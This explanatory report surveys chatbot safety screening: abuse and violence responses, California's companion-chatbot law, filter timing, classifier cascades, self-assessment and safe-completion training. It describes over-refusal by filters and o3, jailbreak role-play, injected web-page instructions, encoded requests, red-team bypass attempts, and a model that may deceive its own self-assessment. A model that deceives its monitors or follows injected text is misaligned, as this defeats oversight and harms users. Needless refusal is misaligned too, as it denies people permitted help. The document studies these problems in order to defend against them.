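Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes how OpenAI responds to users who try to obtain sexual material involving children. ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, presents these responses as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help.

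Keeping the support available is sensible, because a pause without it would cut off someone who might have accepted help. Starting with a short pause also limits the harm if the first flag is wrong. OpenAI developed the approach with child protection organisations and two academics, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan. The collaboration included an independent evaluation of a trial of deterrent messages, but Newsroom America does not report the evaluation's results.

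False alarms are a particular danger for survivors of abuse. Someone who writes "My uncle did this to me when I was nine, and I've never told anyone" uses many of the same words as an abuser. If the filter confused the two, this user could get a warning about the legal consequences and lose access for a day, just after disclosing the abuse for the first time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to recognise the problem, as they have jointly commissioned guidance on how chatbots should respond to such disclosures.

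OpenAI's new tool for detecting abusive images shows why a person should check a flag before anyone makes a serious accusation. In OpenAI's evaluation, the tool flagged 48% fewer images than the existing one while finding about as many abusive ones. But when the company fal tested the tool, its reviewers confirmed only 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the other 28% may have been known material, but the company could not have been sure without looking.

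### When a user threatens someone else

In February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the messages did not show a credible or imminent plan. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives after the attack, and OpenAI later announced it had changed its rules on contacting the police.

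OpenAI had already found the account, so a better classifier would not have changed this outcome. If there was a mistake, it was in the threshold for reporting.

OpenAI described its current procedure in April 2026. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time.

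In 2025, OpenAI had said only that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police. Under the newer wording, OpenAI commits to acting once it judges that a threat is credible.

OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many reports led to arrests or charges. The number therefore does not show whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

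OpenAI gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent. OpenAI's report may have saved the boy's life, but if the accusation is false, it led to an innocent man being detained and kept from his son.

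OpenAI announced some milder measures on 30 October 2026, described in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

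Ending the conversation is much less drastic than reporting the user to the police, but it can still be a mistake. Some people have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. A user who keeps asking for help with these thoughts could seem fixated on violence, and the conversation might end just when a careful reply would have been useful.

### What California requires

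California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. These are, roughly, chatbots that people talk to for company, so many customer service bots are unlikely to count. The law is part of what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls a wave of such legislation.

The enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users without a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol.

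A helpline message is therefore a legal minimum for these chatbots. The operator decides the rest of the reply, and could combine the referral with a refusal or a careful answer. The operator's obligation is less clear when a message is ambiguous. "I feel hopeless" does not plainly express a suicidal thought, and the message about the cat is even less explicit.

To show the notification at the right moment, the operator must detect what the user has expressed. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that operators may need to monitor both prompts and replies in real time. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, without including users' personal information.

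That count will be hard to interpret because it depends on the filter as well as on how many users are in danger. An operator could report a high number because its filter flags every mention of sadness, or a low number because its filter misses most users in danger. The state would learn more if operators also had reviewers check a sample of conversations and reported the filter's precision and recall.

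An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell them that they are talking to an AI and, during long conversations, remind them every three hours to take a break. The law provides civil remedies for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have never told anyone, partly because they assume nobody else will read them. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. The objection concerns safety as well as privacy, because someone with suicidal thoughts who fears a visit from the police may keep quiet or move to a chatbot that has no safeguards.

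OpenAI replies that it limits who sees the conversations and what it passes on. Its reviewers have restricted access through secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. In 2025 it said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police. Its alerts to trusted contacts leave out the conversation.

These limits reduce the harm from a false alarm, but they don't address objections to the scanning itself, because the software has to check everyone's messages to find the few dangerous ones. Users also have little way to judge whether the intrusion is worthwhile. They would need to know how many conversations staff read and how many of those turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures the reports will include.

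The objection is weaker for responses that involve no other person. Software can show a helpline or pass the message to a more careful model without staff reading the conversation. A company can therefore respond automatically to many doubtful cases and keep human review for the few where someone's life may be at risk.

Once a case reaches the police, sharing only part of the conversation can be unfair to the user. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether a message such as "Then I would wait for him by the gate" is part of a plan or an answer to a chatbot's question about how the next chapter of a story begins.

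## What can a filter see before, during and after the reply?

A filter that checks only the user's message misses the chatbot's half of the exchange. A later check can also use the reply, and sometimes the rest of the conversation, but the later it runs, the more of the reply the user may already have read.

### One message, five checks

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My grandmother has forgotten her bank PIN. What will the bank ask me when I call to reset it?" Most people who send this probably want to help, but a few may want to impersonate her. The chatbot might reply that the grandmother has to call the bank herself and can ask it to let a relative help. Or it might begin that way and then suggest how the user could answer the security questions in her name.

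The company could check this exchange at any of five points. To compare the delays, suppose every check takes 0.1 seconds. The main model takes 0.4 seconds to start writing, then writes twelve sentences at half a second each.

| When the check runs | Evidence | First words appear after | Extra computing | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main model starts | The message and any earlier ones | 0.5 s | One short check | Everything in the reply |
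| In parallel with the main model | The same | 0.4 s | One short check, plus the discarded start of any blocked reply | Everything in the reply, if the software waits for the verdict |
| After each sentence of the reply | The message and the reply so far | 1.0 s | Twelve checks | Whatever the user has not yet seen |
| On the finished reply | The message and the whole reply | 6.5 s | One longer check | Everything in the reply |
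| After the user has received the reply | The whole conversation, and perhaps others from the same account | 0.4 s | One longer check, at any convenient time | Further requests, and sometimes use of the answer |

In the third and fourth rows, the software holds text back until it passes the check. If the software shows text immediately, the first words appear after 0.4 seconds, but the user may read something harmful before the check finds it.

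### Before the reply, or alongside it

A check on the message alone should give the PIN question a low score, say 0.05, because most people who ask it are honest. The fraudster's identical message gets the same score, and a better classifier would not help because nothing in the text distinguishes the two users. If the filter passes the message, the company has to rely on the main model to write a reply that is safe to give either user.

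When the message itself is clearly harmful, checking it first prevents the most harm, and the company doesn't pay for a reply.

A parallel check uses the same evidence but saves time. If the filter takes time f and the main model takes time m to produce its first words, the user waits:

- f + m if the filter has to finish first
- the longer of f and m if they run in parallel

With the times above, running them in parallel saves only a tenth of a second. But with a slower filter, such as one that writes out its reasoning and takes 0.9 seconds, the wait falls from 1.3 seconds to 0.9, which would be a clear improvement in a spoken conversation.

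In return, the company pays to generate the beginnings of some replies that it then discards, though this costs little if the filter blocks one message in a hundred. The software also has to hide the first words of each reply until the verdict arrives. If the assistant can send emails or make payments, it should wait for the verdict before doing either, because a payment is harder to take back than a sentence nobody has read.

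### While the main model is writing

Most chatbots stream their replies, showing the words as the main model writes them. A filter can check the reply at intervals and stop it partway through. In the PIN example, the filter might let through the advice that the grandmother should call the bank, then stop the reply when it starts to suggest answers to the security questions.

These checks have to be fast. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. Like Na's earlier LeanGuard, it gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. It takes the user's message, the reply so far and any image, and outputs the probability that the reply is harmful.

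One ResponseGuard check took 67.6 milliseconds on a single graphics card, and an image added 88 milliseconds. A 3-billion-parameter guard model that wrote out its reasoning took about 10 seconds, far too long to repeat after every sentence. The two were about equally accurate on finished replies, with an average F1 of 77.3% for ResponseGuard and 76.6% for the slower model. The slower model did better on users' messages, at 78.7% against 75.9%, mostly because of its results on images.

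Na then gave ResponseGuard harmful answers one sentence at a time. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of them before the end and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, but a chatbot that cut off close to a quarter of its harmless answers would be unusable.

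Na chose this threshold to stop harmful answers early and expects a real product to set a stricter threshold for stopping an answer, which would let more harmful text through. A small change in the threshold made little difference to detection, and ResponseGuard still stopped 94.3% of harmful answers at 0.56.

Repeated checks tend to produce more false alarms because a single mistake is enough to stop the reply. If each check wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability a, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

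1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A filter that checks a harmless twelve-sentence reply after every sentence, with a false-positive rate of 2% per check, has about a 22% chance of flagging it at least once if the checks are independent. The real figure would be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and tend to agree. Even so, a threshold that works well for one check per reply may be far too low for twelve.

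Repeated checks also use more computing power. Suppose the message has 30 tokens and each of the reply's twelve sentences has 20. A single check on the finished reply processes 270 tokens. If each check starts from the beginning, the twelve checks process 1,920 tokens, about seven times as many. Software can avoid most of this extra work by storing the results of earlier checks.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes another filter that works sentence by sentence. It detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.4% on safe replies. That false-positive rate is much lower than ResponseGuard's, but the two filters were tested on different data, so the comparison is rough. According to *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), SentGuard holds back each piece of text until its classifier has cleared it, so the user never sees the sentence that triggers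 a flag.

Other filters check every token, so they can react sooner but have less text to judge. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that any check made during a reply lacks the words still to come. For example, a reply that has reached "A thief who wanted to get past the security questions would" could become either a warning or a set of instructions.

The filter StreamGuard estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a reply are. This could stop a harmful reply before the main model writes the worst part, but it could also stop a reply because of text the model would not have written.

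A company may not need a trained model to enforce a few fixed rules. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* presents a method that applies a narrow written policy exactly, even though the text arrives in pieces. A company might use a similar method to stop its chatbot from ever printing an internal password. The method can't detect paraphrases, so it would not help with the advice about security questions.

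### On the finished reply

A check on the finished reply can use context that is missing partway through. Suppose the chatbot describes how thieves get past security questions, then explains how a grandmother can protect herself. A check halfway through might flag this as instructions for fraud, while a check on the whole reply could recognise it as a warning. The full reply can also reveal that several sentences that look harmless separately together describe a harmful plan.

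The disadvantage is the wait. In the example, the user would look at an empty screen for 6.5 seconds. The delay matters less for a one-sentence answer or for an assistant that drafts emails in the background.

A company could avoid the delay by streaming the reply, checking it at the end and deleting it if necessary. But the user may have read or copied it by then. The check can still keep harmful text out of the saved conversation and alert the company to an account that needs attention.

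### Using the expensive model only when necessary

At every one of these points, the company also has to choose how much to spend on the check. One way to save money is a cascade, such as OpenAI's use of small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner. A cheap classifier checks all the traffic and sends only the doubtful cases to a stronger model. If the cheap check costs c₁, the strong one costs c₂, and a share e of the messages goes on to the second step, the average cost per message is:

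C = c₁ + e × c₂

In the earlier example, 5,000 of a million messages are harmful. Checking all million would cost $10 with the cheap classifier and $2,000 with the strong model. In the cascade, the cheap classifier checks every message and passes 98% of the harmful ones (4,900) and 5% of the harmless ones (49,750) to the strong model. These make up 5.5% of the total and cost $109 to check, so the cascade costs $119.

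The average delay falls too. If the fast check takes 20 milliseconds and the strong one 400, the average is about 42 milliseconds. But the 5.5% of messages that go through both checks take 420 milliseconds, and most of those are harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.

The cascade misses the 100 harmful messages that the cheap classifier clears. Its effect on false alarms depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the strong model, used alone, would wrongly flag 1% of the harmless messages, or 9,950. If its mistakes are independent of the cheap classifier's, only about 500 of these false alarms remain in the cascade. If both models flag the same harmless messages, all 9,950 could remain. A developer should therefore look for two models that make different mistakes.

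Pereira, in *SafeChat*, describes a cascade that the delivery company DoorDash uses to moderate chat between people. DoorDash previously relied on a large language model alone. Now fast internal models handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest on several scales. DoorDash can also test a new rule on old messages before applying it to new ones. Pereira reports fewer safety incidents and shorter delays on a service with millions of messages a day. A chatbot company has a harder choice about where to put its cascade, because it has a reply to check as well as a message.

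For chatbots, the first screening step that takes the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that uses the token vectors the main model has already computed instead of processing the text again. It therefore can't start before the main model does, but it can classify the message before the main model writes anything.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. For example, it might pass messages that score below 0.1, flag those above 0.9, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification.

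A cascade that sent 8% of messages to Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about 2% of the cost. By the formula above, sending 8% of messages to Flash would cost at least 8% as much as sending them all, so the cheaper cascade must have sent fewer messages, or mostly short ones.

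The probes had trouble with long messages after training on short ones. When a probe averages its scores over all the tokens, the harmless text in a long document dilutes the score of one harmful paragraph. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short stretch of text. Their work has helped Google put probes into the public version of Gemini, but they caution that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

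### Anthropic's classifiers for message and reply together

Anthropic once used separate classifiers for the user's message and the reply, and the reply classifier did not receive the message. This was a weakness because some replies look harmless without the question. For example, "Her date of birth and her mother's maiden name" looks innocent on its own, but it is harmful as an answer to "What do I need to get into my neighbour's bank account?"

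*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one joint classifier. It scores the message alone before the reply begins. Then, as the main model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the message and the reply so far.

The researchers compared four systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid testers to try to get such help, and counted a serious weakness whenever a single method produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

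| System | Computing cost compared with the old system | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Joint classifiers in a two-step cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first step | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

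In the third system in the table, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per run as the second, which received about 10% of the traffic. By the formula above, the first step accounts for 0.33 of every 0.43 units of compute, or 77%, which is also the share Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, they had to reduce the first step's compute, so they replaced its classifier with a probe. Some of the earlier saving came from the newer version of the second classifier rather than from the cascade, since that version already used a third as much compute as the original joint classifier.

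There is less evidence on security because the testers found few weaknesses. They found one in the fourth system in 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate they would have found between one and two, so this result does not show that the fourth system is safer. The three joint systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old system's rate. This is better evidence for judging message and reply together, though it rests on only 21 cases in all. No tester found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

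In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused. That upper limit is half the false-positive rate of the narrow filter in the earlier example. But the system covers only a few kinds of weapons, and a filter for fraud or harassment would face many more borderline cases.

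Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its first-generation system increased refusals by 0.38% and computation by 23%. The old system in the table is a later version of that system, and it refused only 0.073% of queries. The new system refuses 0.05%, about a third fewer than that later version, and Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to computation.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange. If two exchanges began with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for that paragraph, which could cause false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe could then give the shared paragraph a low score, while training still heavily penalised high scores in harmless exchanges.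 They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop a reply.

In the December trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier. The system then combined the raw scores of the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −4, z is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33. The probe's score alone would have given a probability of 0.88. Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes more often than two ordinary classifiers did.

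### After the user has received the reply

A review after the reply can't stop the user from reading it, but it causes no delay and can take into account what happened next. If the user with the PIN question later asks, "How do I make my voice sound older?", the first message looks more suspicious. The company can still refuse further help, close the account or, in some cases, warn the bank.

Anthropic has used a method of this kind since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Right after each reply, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence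 explanation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they don't show whether both models overlook the same kind of fraud.

If the stronger classifier would flag 5,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 3,900 of those and 9,950 others. Only 28% of its flags would be right, so closing an account over a single flag would be a mistake.

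The method takes little extra computation because the software keeps the results of processing the conversation in memory, in the KV cache. A separate guard model would have to process the whole conversation again, often with a long policy. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Claude writes about ten tokens per assessment, which adds less than 2% to the computation. Users don't see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

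The same report describes how Anthropic trained Claude to do this. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, wrote example assessments based on Anthropic's safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. Some of the training conversations showed Claude helping with harmful requests, so Anthropic trained it only on the assessments, not the replies, to avoid teaching it to give such help. In a second stage, Claude wrote its own assessments and was rewarded when they had the right format, correctly identified the harm and any refusal, and set a priority close to the stronger model's.

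Claude seems to have learned more than a fixed list of harms. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell, staying above 80% for fraud.

Self-assessment improves with the ability of the main model. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) reports recall for four model sizes at a 1% false-positive rate: about 16% for the smallest, 44% and 53% for the middle two, and 96% for the largest. The 78% for Fable 5 comes from a sample of real traffic, so it probably isn't comparable with these figures. A company whose chatbot runs on a small model would probably do better with a separate guard model, since the smallest model missed about five out of six harmful conversations.

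The method was less successful at blocking attacks as they happened. In a test with 24 tasks, attackers succeeded in 19 (79%) without blocking and 13 (54%) with it. When a message is blocked immediately, attackers can see which one caused the problem and reword it. When self-assessment ran silently in the background, it flagged 21 of the 24 attacks, but a silent flag does not stop the attacker from getting the answer.

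In an example Anthropic published, a user asks Claude for a script that encrypts a folder, saying it is for a company security exercise, and Claude writes it. The user then asks for changes that turn the script into ransomware, and Claude makes them. The hidden assessment records that Claude did not refuse and gives the conversation the highest priority, 10. By this point the user has the code, but Anthropic can still look at the account and try to prevent the next attack.

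Each night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. This makes the false-positive rate more tolerable. A business with 100 harmless conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would get one false flag a day on average, and five or more on only about one day in 300. If 20 of the 100 conversations were harmful instead, it would typically get about 16 flags.

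This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A hospital or a security firm, for example, may discuss alarming subjects all day and collect many false flags. Anthropic has a partial remedy for security firms, which is to let an administrator add a description of the permitted research to the assessment instruction. Claude then passes work that fits the description but still flags other attacks.

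The reported results suggest that the background review finds misuse that other filters miss. More than half of the offending organisations it identified had not triggered any of Anthropic's other safeguards in the previous month. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, a programming tool, to automate a scam in which fraudsters gain people's trust and then take their savings. About a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules did not cover. Some of these flags may point to new kinds of harm, and others may be mistakes.

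Because Claude both writes the reply and assesses the conversation, it may repeat its mistakes. If it believed the story about the grandmother when it replied, it may believe it again during the assessment. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers acknowledge that models tend to judge their own behaviour leniently. They also warn that a model that can deceive people in its replies could do the same in its assessments. Claude may also have inherited any blind spots of the stronger model used to train it.

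Self-assessment is on by default, and the way to avoid it is a business agreement under which Anthropic keeps no conversation data. Without that data, misuse spread over many requests is hard to detect. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November Anthropic opened a public trial of a service that looks for such misuse among these customers while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

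## Should screening come before or after the system reasons about the message?

The main model should usually reason about a message before anything blocks it, because the model can consider context and give a partial answer. A filter that blocks messages in advance is worth the false alarms mainly when a single harmful answer could do enormous damage. Even then, the filter works best alongside the model's own judgement, because each catches some messages that the other misses.

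### The case for screening first

A small filter in front of the main model is cheap to run, and the company avoids the cost of generating replies to the messages it blocks. In the earlier example of a platform with a billion posts, screening with the small model cost a fiftieth as much as with the large one.

A separate classifier is also harder to manipulate. Suppose a user spends several messages persuading a chatbot to play a retired fraudster with no secrets, then asks the character how to get a grandmother's bank PIN. Developers train the main model to follow instructions and stay in character, which makes a harmful answer more likely. The classifier only returns a score, and if it receives only the last message, the role play can't affect it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models are poor at judging context but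 are at least isolated from whatever prompt manipulated the main model. But a classifier that sees only the last message also misses earlier messages that would make the last one look suspicious.

Screening first can also prevent side effects. An assistant that can open files and send emails may start using these tools while it is still working out what the user wants. A model that reads a web page to decide whether the page is safe also reads any instruction hidden there, such as one to forward the user's inbox. A filter that blocks the page first keeps the instruction from reaching the model.

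In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) makes the more speculative argument that training a model to resist persistent, skilled attempts to get help with weapons has to be so intensive that the model may start to misbehave around anything resembling the forbidden subject. If so, a company might do better to train the main model less heavily and use a filter to block more of these requests. But the argument is based on a single incident, which can't show how common the problem is.

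### The case for letting the model reason first

The wording of a message is often a poor guide to whether an answer would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same electrical specifications, which someone could use to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One is worded like a physics exercise and the other begins with "Tell me how". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

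A filter could make the same mistake, and it can only pass the request, block it or send it elsewhere. A capable model can explain the general safety rules for fireworks displays, leave out the specifications and offer to draft questions for the equipment supplier. This response gives a professional some help but offers little of use to someone planning an attack.

Capable models can also judge harm better than specialised filters. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared such filters with general language models in early 2025. Simply asking a general model whether a message was harmful worked better than any of the filters. Two filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including hacking. Some filters seemed to react to the form of a jailbreak rather than its content,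 flagging even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template.

The comparison puts tools built to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content at a disadvantage. But Llama Guard, which Meta designed to detect harmful content, also did worse than the general models. Guard models have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller now. The result is stronger evidence for using a capable judge than for any particular order, because a company could put a general model in front of the main one if it were willing to pay for both.

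### How models learn to reason about safety rules

Older safety training showed a model many examples of good and bad answers and left it to work out the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules themselves. OpenAI used it for o1, its first series of reasoning models, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
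2. It gives the model a message together with the relevant safety rules. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the rules, and then an answer. Another model, which also has the rules, removes the poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the remaining examples and trains the model on the message, the reasoning and the answer. The model therefore has to learn the rules well enough to recall them.
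4. The model practises on further messages, and a reward model with access to the rules scores its answers.

The third step saves time later. A company could instead include all its rules with every message, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this slows the model down and that the model may still overlook the rule it needs. Researchers outside OpenAI have adapted the method for models that anyone can download. For *STAR-1* (2025), they wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had a model produce reasoning based on them.

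OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asked how to take payments for a pornographic site without the police tracing them, and who disguised the request by replacing each letter with another. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, recognised the trick, recalled the rule against helping people break the law and refused. A simple filter can miss such a message. In the CeSIA test, LLM Guard caught none of the harmful requests that the researchers wrote in a common computer encoding.

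OpenAI reports that o1 was better than its earlier model GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering the XSTest questions, which are harmless but contain alarming words. The XSTest result matters because a model could give fewer harmful answers just by refusing more often. However, o1 was also more capable in general, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the safety training.

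### From refusing to answering safely

Deliberative alignment still taught o1 and o3 mainly to decide between answering and refusing, which is how o3 came to treat the two pyrotechnic requests so differently. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. In this method, called safe-completion training, one model scores how safe an answer is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

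r = h × s

Suppose a user asks what a bank will want to know before it resets a grandmother's PIN. With invented scores, three possible answers might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests how to pass the security questions in her name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains that she must call, and how to get permission to help her | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

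The third answer scores by far the highest, so training makes the model more likely to give it. That answer is safe to give whether or not this user is honest, so the model does not have to determine which.

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy now depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing substantially easier, rather than on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but not in enough detail to follow. If a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

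Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of the same model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT messages about illegal activity, some of them harmless, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

| Comparison | Training | Replies rated safe | Rated the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
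| Same model | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The new training made replies much more helpful without making them less safe. In a larger test with automatic grading, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on clearly malicious ones. Some of that gain must come from other differences between the models. When only the safety training differed, safety improved on ambiguous requests but stayed about the same on malicious ones, and fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity.

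GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were less serious than o3's. On 620 messages about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The evidence on needless refusals is less direct, because the researchers measured helpfulness and did not count refusals. The new training improved helpfulness on harmless messages by a small but statistically significant amount. On malicious messages, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the scale gives bare refusals the lowest score. Much of that gain may therefore come from the model explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives.

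Reviewers still rated one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's replies unsafe. The messages covered difficult subjects, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. But a company worried about catastrophic harm could not rely on this training alone.

OpenAI has continued to move towards relying on its models' judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, introduces a new version of the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the new version, models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining under human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm still means keeping to firm safety boundaries, as well as considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

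In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in practice to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, where a model needs judgement. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect it (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

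### A theorem about the limits of filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models cannot be made safe by any filter that checks the user's message and runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a fixed, long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure.

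Start with any source of varied, harmless messages. If the assumption holds, there is a model and a second source of messages such that:

- messages from the second source can make the model produce harmful output
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

For messages like these, the filter's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by only a negligible amount. A filter that flags 1% of the harmless messages would catch about 1% of the harmful ones. To catch nearly all the harmful messages, it would have to block nearly all the harmless ones too. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that may rewrite a message, within certain limits, before passing it on.

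A related theorem shows that checking the reply does not always solve the problem either. For any model, there is a second model whose replies are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies, even if the filter has more time than the model itself.

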